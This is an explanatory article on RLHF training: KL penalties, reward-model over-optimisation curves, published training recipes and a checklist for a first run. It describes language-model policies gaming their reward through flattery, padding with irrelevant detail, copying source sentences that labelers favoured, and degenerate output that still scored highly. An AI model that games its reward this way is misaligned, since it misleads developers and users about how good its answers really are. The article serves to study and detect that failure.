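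$k_3$ is a sound loss when the samples come from a fixed distribution. Sun and colleagues use it to limit how far the new policy moves from the previous one, which generated their samples. They label the result as the divergence of the new policy from the old one, but with samples from the old policy, $k_3$ estimates the divergence of the old policy from the new one. The two divergences are nearly equal for small updates, and the gradient is correct for the one $k_3$ estimates.

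### Steering β towards a target

The right β depends on the scale of the reward, and even a fixed value does not give a predictable result. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β after each batch:

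$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 batches, and a style run has roughly 1,950. The slow adjustment keeps one noisy measurement from changing the objective abruptly.

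The target divergences were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, where nats are the units that result from using natural logarithms. The continuations had 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.4 per token. With 5,000 human comparisons per task, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for cheerfulness.

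In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the text stayed fluent because the KL penalty still kept the policy close to the reference model. The instructions had told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy learned to write them. In the example of the two answers, reversing the reward at β = 1 gives the worse answer a probability of 0.731. The divergence from the reference model is 0.111, the same as for the correct policy. Researchers can therefore catch this kind of error by reading a few samples during training, but not by measuring the KL divergence.

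Besides restraining the policy, researchers can retrain the reward model so that it still fits the policy as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers throughout training. Retraining made no clear difference on the style tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's summaries. The preference was 64% in the paper's results table but 71% in its introduction. Continuous collection made labeling quality hard to control, so the researchers recommended collecting comparisons in large batches between training runs.

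### How true quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation occurs when answers get worse as their scores rise. Measuring it with people is expensive because it takes many judgements at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained policies with PPO against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They used a KL penalty in only one experiment.

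The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, a divergence of about 20 nats, where the gold score is 1.8 above its starting value. By 148 nats, the score has fallen back to its starting value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

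Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

The experiment with the penalty casts doubt on the usual account of what it does. At a given divergence from the starting point, a larger β raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. A developer who watched only the proxy score would therefore have seen an improvement that did not exist. The penalty also made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping the run earlier would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend strongly on their settings, which were mostly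 PPO's defaults.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping training at a chosen divergence is therefore an implicit form of regularization, but it questions whether the Bayesian result applies exactly in this case. The doubt is reasonable because many policies lie at the same distance from the reference model and only one of them is $\pi^{\star}$.

Divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Choosing the best of $n$ samples has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and only 10 for 60,000. PPO moved much further for the same gain, partly because its updates can change the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. A limit in nats that suits one algorithm may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

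Part of the gap between the two scores needs no exploitation at all. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, selecting high proxy scores also selects favourable noise. When both are normally distributed, the share of each extra proxy point that is real equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise variance is half the gold variance, two-thirds of each point gained reflects a real increase in the gold score. This share is always positive, so such noise could slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. The observed decline must have another cause, such as larger errors on unusual answers.

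The square root in the curve has a simple explanation for ideal policies. If the scores of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $\pi^{\star}$ raises the average score by $s^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating β gives

$$\text{gain} = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

which is a straight line in $d$. Korbak and colleagues listed a relationship of this form, observed during real training, as something the Bayesian view had yet to explain. The calculation covers the best policies for different values of β, and a policy in the middle of training need not be one of them.

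### Later evidence on drift

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve of Gao and colleagues to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in $d$. The data therefore support a peak but don't determine the shape of the curve.

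*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the range in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. A widening gap between the two rewards or a growing divergence does not qualify by itself. The paper also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no explicit law for its effect, which a developer with a labeling budget would most like to know.

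This stricter definition helps interpret a small test in which GRPO drifted further than PPO. Sun and colleagues included GRPO when they compared PPO with their own method, RGPO, on HH-RLHF.

| Method | Explicit penalty for leaving the reference model | Reward | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | β = 0.05 | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | None | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
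| RGPO | β = 0.05 | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

In the paper's text, GRPO's drift is given as 2.1 times PPO's, but the figures in the table give 1.8. The 2.1 ratio is for the comparison with RGPO, as a figure caption in the same paper correctly states. The measurements may also be wrong, because GRPO's divergence was already about 0.25 at the first iteration, when the policy should still have been almost identical to the reference model. If the calculation added a constant offset, none of these ratios describes the true drift.

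The comparison also doesn't show that GRPO diverged more because it lacks a critic. GRPO normally includes a penalty, but Sun and colleagues ran it without one, while PPO had one. They call GRPO's growing divergence a textbook sign of over-optimisation, but their only measure of quality was the reward model, so it is unclear whether the answers got worse. The differences in reward are within the variation between seeds. The comparison shows only that the policy without a penalty moved further from its starting point than the policies with one, which is unsurprising.

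### What drift looks like in the answers

Loss of diversity is the symptom that follows most directly from the mathematics. In the two-answer example, a user who samples twice gets the same answer 61% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. Korbak and colleagues cite reports that maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code. Researchers measure diversity by the entropy of the next-token probabilities and by how often phrases repeat. Some loss is intended, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also becomes less varied. Counting the different acceptable answers to a prompt is therefore more useful than counting all the different answers.

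Answers often become longer because labelers, and the reward models trained on their choices, tend to favour detail. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives padding with irrelevant details and repeating key phrases as examples of how a policy might exploit a reward model, but does not measure them. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, correcting for length in the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The same study found that smaller models, and models held closer to the reference, relied more on simple features such as length. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference may therefore favour padding, because padding requires little change in the policy.

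Answers can grow longer during training because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, or because GRPO divides the loss by answer length, which can lengthen wrong answers. To tell these causes apart, a developer can check whether longer answers to the same prompt get higher scores, and whether an independent judge still prefers the trained model when the compared answers are equally long.

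Flattery is harder to catch, because flattering text is fluent and the reference model already produces some of it. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 for a compliment to the user, as in the earlier example, and the reference model ends 2% of its answers with one. The best policy then includes a compliment in 3% of its answers at β = 1, 5% at β = 0.5, 75% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. Even a policy that always adds a compliment, and is otherwise unchanged, diverges from the reference model by only 3.9 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 and 10 nats, so neither limit would prevent it.

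If labelers prefer compliments, a reward model that favors compliments is accurate, and training it better will not help. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem with summaries, despite the penalty. Their policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The source supported every claim in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the untrained model. But labelers liked a copy of the source's first three sentences even better, and the researchers suspected that some labelers had used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers had not told labelers to penalise copying, and they noticed the problem only after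 it had shaped the reward.

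## Published recipes and the settings that make them work

Developers' own reports show that policy gradients are the usual way to do reinforcement learning on language models. They also show that most developers who publish details have trained without a critic since 2025, and that automatic checks have replaced much of the reward that once came from human comparisons. Most of these recipes are modified versions of the one OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022.

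### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the outputs of all three, and the critic started as a copy of it. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including rankings for 33,000 prompts.

The policy started from a supervised model trained for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. It then sampled 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt. Training used each batch of 512 answers once, split into eight minibatches, so the run took about 500 batches and 4,000 gradient steps. The clip limit was 0.2, the sampling temperature was 1 and there was no discounting. The KL coefficient β was 0.02. Labelers rated the answers poorly when β was 0 or 2, and the best results came at 0.01 to 0.02.

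PPO alone made the models worse at some standard language tasks, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a pretraining term to the objective $J$:

$$J_{\text{total}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

$z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and the weight γ was 27.8. The program also trained on eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, which doubled the training time. The results below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, without examples in the prompt.

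| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need calculation (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The extra term recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost on SQuADv2 but little of that lost on DROP. The supervised model also scored poorly on DROP, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the decline on that benchmark.

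A stronger KL penalty could not substitute for the pretraining term. On the smallest model, raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, sharply reduced the reward and still did not fix the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP. This is probably because the penalty compares the policy with the reference only on the training prompts, which were mostly customer requests. It does not directly limit changes elsewhere, whereas the pretraining term trains the model on other kinds of text.

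Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and PPO, but labelers also preferred the models trained with PPO to those with only supervised fine-tuning. The pretraining term made little difference to their preferences. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

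Training the largest model with PPO and the pretraining term took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so this stage added less than 2% to the compute used for pretraining.

### From PPO to DPO

Anthropic described a similar assistant a month later in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers also used PPO, but they collected new comparisons and retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week. Their KL coefficient was only 0.001, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

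For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In the early rounds, it fine-tuned the model on the best of several sampled answers, and it added PPO only at the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) replaced PPO with DPO. Meta reported that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

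Many open developers had already chosen DPO as well. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists Zephyr 7B, Tülu 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B as models trained with it. By then, policy gradients were no longer the obvious default for training on human preferences, at least among developers who published their methods.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return of policy gradients

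Verifiable rewards brought policy gradients back into use. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a pretrained model without any supervised stage. Automatic checks scored the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for these problems because it expected the policy to exploit one.

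A later version of the report, published in *Nature*, gives the settings. Each gradient step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The current policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift but still let the policy move far from its starting point over time.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, but its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages. The released R1 model also had two supervised stages, the second with about 800,000 examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 as learning to reason from reinforcement learning alone, which is true only of R1-Zero. R1's last reinforcement learning stage had 1,700 steps and combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness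 and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because training on them for longer led the policy to exploit them.

Other developers adopted similar methods in 2025. Reports on Alibaba's *Qwen3*, Xiaomi's *MiMo*, Mistral's *Magistral*, MiniMax's *MiniMax-M1*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, Zhipu AI's *GLM-4.5* and the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* describe policy-gradient training without a critic. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report does too.

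| Developer and model | Date | Optimiser | Critic | KL penalty | Reward source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | March 2022 | PPO | Yes | 0.02 | Human comparisons |
| Anthropic's assistant | April 2022 | PPO | Yes | 0.001 | Human comparisons |
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | Best-of-several fine-tuning, then PPO | For PPO | 0.005 or 0.01, depending on model size | Human comparisons |
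| Meta, Llama 3 | July 2024 | Best-of-several fine-tuning and DPO | No | Built into DPO, β = 0.1 | Human comparisons |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | GRPO | No | 0.001 for R1-Zero | Checks, with preference reward models at the end |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | May 2025 | GRPO | No | Not stated | Checks, then also reward models |
| Xiaomi, MiMo | May 2025 | Modified GRPO | No | None | Checks |
| Mistral, Magistral | June 2025 | Modified GRPO | No | None | Checks |
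| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | CISPO | No | None | Checks and reward models |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Own method with a group-mean baseline | No | Towards the previous policy | Checks and the model's own judgements against written criteria |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | GRPO | No | None | Checks, human preferences and model feedback |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO, then modified GRPO | No | None after DPO | Preference pairs, then checks and a model judge |
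| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | GRPO | No | Weak or absent for mathematics | Checks and reward models |

Some recent recipes adapt older methods. *Kimi K2* adds a supervised loss on selected high-quality text to prevent forgetting, as InstructGPT did with pretraining text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the $k_3$ formula for the KL penalty but multiplies it by the importance ratio, which corrects the gradient error that arises when $k_3$ alone is used as a loss.

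Critics are still in use. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) used both *VAPO*, which has a critic, and DAPO, which does not. DeepSeek found, in the *Nature* version of its R1 report, that PPO did clearly worse than GRPO on mathematics with λ at 0.95 but nearly as well with λ at 1. That fits the earlier evidence that PPO's problems come more from the critic's later predictions than from its use as a baseline.

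### Preferences, checks and undisclosed methods

Whether policy gradients dominate depends on the type of reward. Every recipe in the table that trains on verifiable rewards uses them. For human preferences, developers have used PPO, DPO, best-of-several fine-tuning and GRPO with a reward model, and several have combined these methods. *Olmo 3* uses DPO for preference pairs and a policy gradient for verifiable rewards.

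In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe GRPO as widely used for reasoning models. They separate the choice of reward from the choice of optimiser, which explains how GRPO can train on either kind of reward.

Closed developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model went through RLHF but omits the training method, model size and data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still mentioned reinforcement learning in their public model reports through 2025, but usually didn't name the optimiser, give the KL coefficient or say whether they used a critic. The shift away from critics is therefore well established only for developers who publish their recipes, many of them Chinese companies that release model weights.

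### Teaching the model to stop

Two runs with the same algorithm can differ because of details that most reports leave out. Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 of these details while reproducing the summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 picked their best model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

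A common mistake in supervised training, before reinforcement learning begins, is to use the end-of-sequence token for padding as well. Padding tokens fill short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the loss ignores them. When the two tokens are the same, the loss also ignores the real end of the answer, so the model never learns to stop and often continues until it reaches the length limit. A separate padding token prevents this.

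The end token also matters for the reward, because training fits the reward model's output only at that position. For one summary that ended "leave me alone?", the output was −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. A program that read the score two tokens early would have recorded the summary as bad instead of fairly good.

An answer that reaches the length limit has no end token and therefore no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed reward of −1, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. This discourages unfinished answers only if finished ones usually score higher than −1. In Huang and colleagues' examples, however, the largest reward model gave two finished summaries from a supervised model scores of −3.4 and −4.0, so with that reward model the policy could have received a higher reward by not finishing. A developer can avoid this by checking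 the scores of ordinary finished answers before choosing the penalty.

Long reasoning needs different treatment, because a truncated answer might have reached a correct solution if it had continued. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DAPO*, ByteDance's open reproduction of R1-Zero's training on Qwen2.5-32B. They added one change at a time to GRPO and measured accuracy on AIME problems.

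| Change, added to those above it | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Leave truncated answers out of the loss | 36% |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they approach the length limit | 41% |
| Average the loss over all tokens in the batch | 42% |
| Replace groups whose answers all score the same | 50% |

The gradual penalty for an answer of length $\ell$ was

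$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384 \\ -(\ell - 16{,}384)/4{,}096 & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

An answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5. The gradual penalty encourages the policy to shorten an answer before it is cut off, whereas a sudden penalty at the limit could give two almost identical answers very different rewards. The two changes to the handling of long answers account for 9 of the 20 points gained, although the order of the additions affects how much each appears to contribute, and small differences on AIME mean little.

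### Scaling and shaping the reward

A large reward can produce a large update, so many PPO programs rescale the scores. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, compared several ways to do this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on Chinese data. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation barely changed the course of training. Normalising them and then limiting their range made it more stable:

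$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

A tight limit discards information. The four answers about the blue sky have normalised scores of 1.387, 0.277, −0.277 and −1.387. With δ at 0.3, they become 0.3, 0.277, −0.277 and −0.3, so the best answer now scores barely higher than the clumsy one. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, this setting only delayed the problem. KL divergence and other warning signs continued to rise, and the researchers expected the policy to collapse with longer training. Of the methods they tested for constraining the policy, only a penalty on its entropy or KL divergence kept training stable for long.

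That conclusion applies mainly to long training against a learned reward model, because most of the 2025 recipes that dropped the KL penalty relied largely on automatic checks.

Reward whitening, another form of scaling, rescales the rewards in a batch to a standard deviation of 1 but keeps their mean. Huang and colleagues found that it unexpectedly made summaries shorter. It also lowered their win rate, although summaries of similar length were about equally good with and without it.

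Whitening may shorten answers because it subtracts the mean reward from every token, though they did not test this. PPO stores a reward for each token, and most of these are close to zero. Suppose every answer has 40 tokens and receives 2.0 on the last token and 0 on the others. The mean reward per token is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.312, so whitening turns each zero into −0.16 and the final 2.0 into about 6.2. Each additional token then lowers the total by 0.16, and ten extra tokens lower it by as much as losing half a point of the original score. If the mean reward were negative, whitening would favour longer answers.

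Rewards from automatic checks also have a scaling problem, because a strict check gives no credit for partial success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared three rewards for models that search for answers to questions. One gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, and another used token F1, which measures how many words the answer and the reference share. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", exact match gives 0 and token F1 gives 0.8. The exact-match reward did worst with all three random seeds, even when success was measured by exact match.

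Partial credit helps a group-based method because it can give different scores to answers that would otherwise score the same. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), every answer scored zero in 18.34% of groups, so those groups contributed nothing to GRPO's reward gradient. The paper addresses this with a reward that combines a measure of search results with a grading scheme based on experts' judgements. A more detailed reward also gives the policy more to exploit, so the partial credit has to reflect real progress.

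### Learning rates and numerical precision

Published learning rates for training all of a model's parameters are usually between about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on their two smaller models, every PPO run with a learning rate above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged unless it included the pretraining term. Zheng and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and about three times that for the critic. Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for every stage and model size, which avoided the separate searches in the original work.

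Apart from the learning rate, Huang and colleagues' PPO settings are close to InstructGPT's.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers in total | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Answers per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 8 | 4 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clip limit ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
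| Critic's starting point | Reward model | Reward model |

A higher learning rate can work when most parameters are frozen. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) used a rate of $10^{-5}$ for models that process both images and text. It trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The reference model is the same network with the added matrices switched off, so it needs no second copy in memory. For PPO, the paper still trained a critic with its own added matrices, which are far smaller than a full second model.

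Small learning rates make numerical precision important. The usual optimisers change each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, or about 0.000003 in Huang and colleagues' runs. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. If a program kept its weights only in that format, adding 0.000003 to a weight of 0.01 would round back to 0.01, and many weights would never change. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by calculating with 16-bit weights but applying the updates to a 32-bit copy.

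Numerical precision also affects how closely the generating and training programs match. During the training of *MiniMax-M1*, the two programs gave the same tokens noticeably different probabilities, which kept the reward from rising. MiniMax traced the difference to the model's output layer. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities above 0.99, and the reward began to increase.

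Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler change in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They replaced bfloat16 with float16, another 16-bit format, in both the training and inference programs, and reported more stable training without changing the algorithm. Float16 rounds numbers eight times more finely but covers a smaller range, so the training program has to rescale gradients to keep them from vanishing or overflowing.

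Some numerical differences are harmless. Huang and colleagues found that padding prompts on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by only about 0.0005. Dropout is more damaging because it changes a token's probability from one calculation to the next, so importance ratios differ from 1 before any update. Huang and colleagues therefore disabled dropout in every stage.

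### What the reward curve misses

In ordinary PPO runs, Zheng and colleagues found that the reward rose and the training loss settled down, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and the signs were higher KL divergence, longer answers and lower perplexity.

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the tokens it produces. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. It is 1.77 for tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and 1 if the model is certain of every token. As with entropy, a rapid fall is a warning sign, though a gradual one is normal.

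Huang and colleagues saw a more extreme failure in two runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, where the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward. Even after the penalty, both runs ended with more total reward than the runs that trained normally. But GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from the two failed runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to leave out the spaces between words.

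The 1-billion-parameter reward models had already shown signs of a problem. On average, they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, worse than chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger models. Their accuracy on human comparisons was 63%, which looks acceptable beside the largest model's 69%. Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy can mislead. One of their reward models was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results when it started from the earlier version.

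Length also affects how to interpret Huang and colleagues' main results. PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised model's, and its win rate rose with length. PPO still won when they compared summaries of similar length, but a single overall win rate would have mixed that advantage with the effect of length.

### An order of checks for a first run

These checks assume a learned reward model. The ones that need no training come first because they take little compute and a failure in any of them makes everything after it meaningless.

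1. Sample 100 or so answers from the supervised model and count how many stop on their own. If many reach the length limit, fix the padding and end tokens before doing anything else.
2. Score those answers and the human demonstrations. Confirm that the program reads each score at the end token, that the penalty for unfinished answers is lower than almost every finished answer's score, and that an independent judge usually agrees with the reward model about which of two answers is better.
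3. Sample several answers to each prompt and plot the spread of their scores. If most groups have nearly identical scores, change the prompts or the reward, since a different optimiser will not create a signal.
4. Run one batch without updating the policy. Every importance ratio should be close to 1 and the KL divergence from the reference model close to 0. If they aren't, look for dropout, mismatched software or an error in lining up tokens with their probabilities.
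5. If there is a critic, train it on the frozen policy's answers and check its explained variance and the average advantage at each token position.
6. Train for 20 to 50 batches and read samples from each end of the reward range. This catches a reversed sign, which the KL divergence does not reveal.
7. During the full run, plot the reward model's score and the KL divergence separately, because their combined total can hide a trade between them. Next to them, plot answer length, the share of unfinished answers, perplexity and the clipped fraction.
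8. At regular intervals, have people or a judge that played no part in training compare the policy's answers with the supervised model's on new prompts. Plot the win rate for answers of similar length.

If the win rate falls at two evaluations in a row while the reward model's score keeps rising, the developer should stop training and return to the checkpoint with the best win rate. A sudden jump in KL divergence, answer length or unfinished answers, or a sudden drop in perplexity, is a reason to pause and measure the win rate early.
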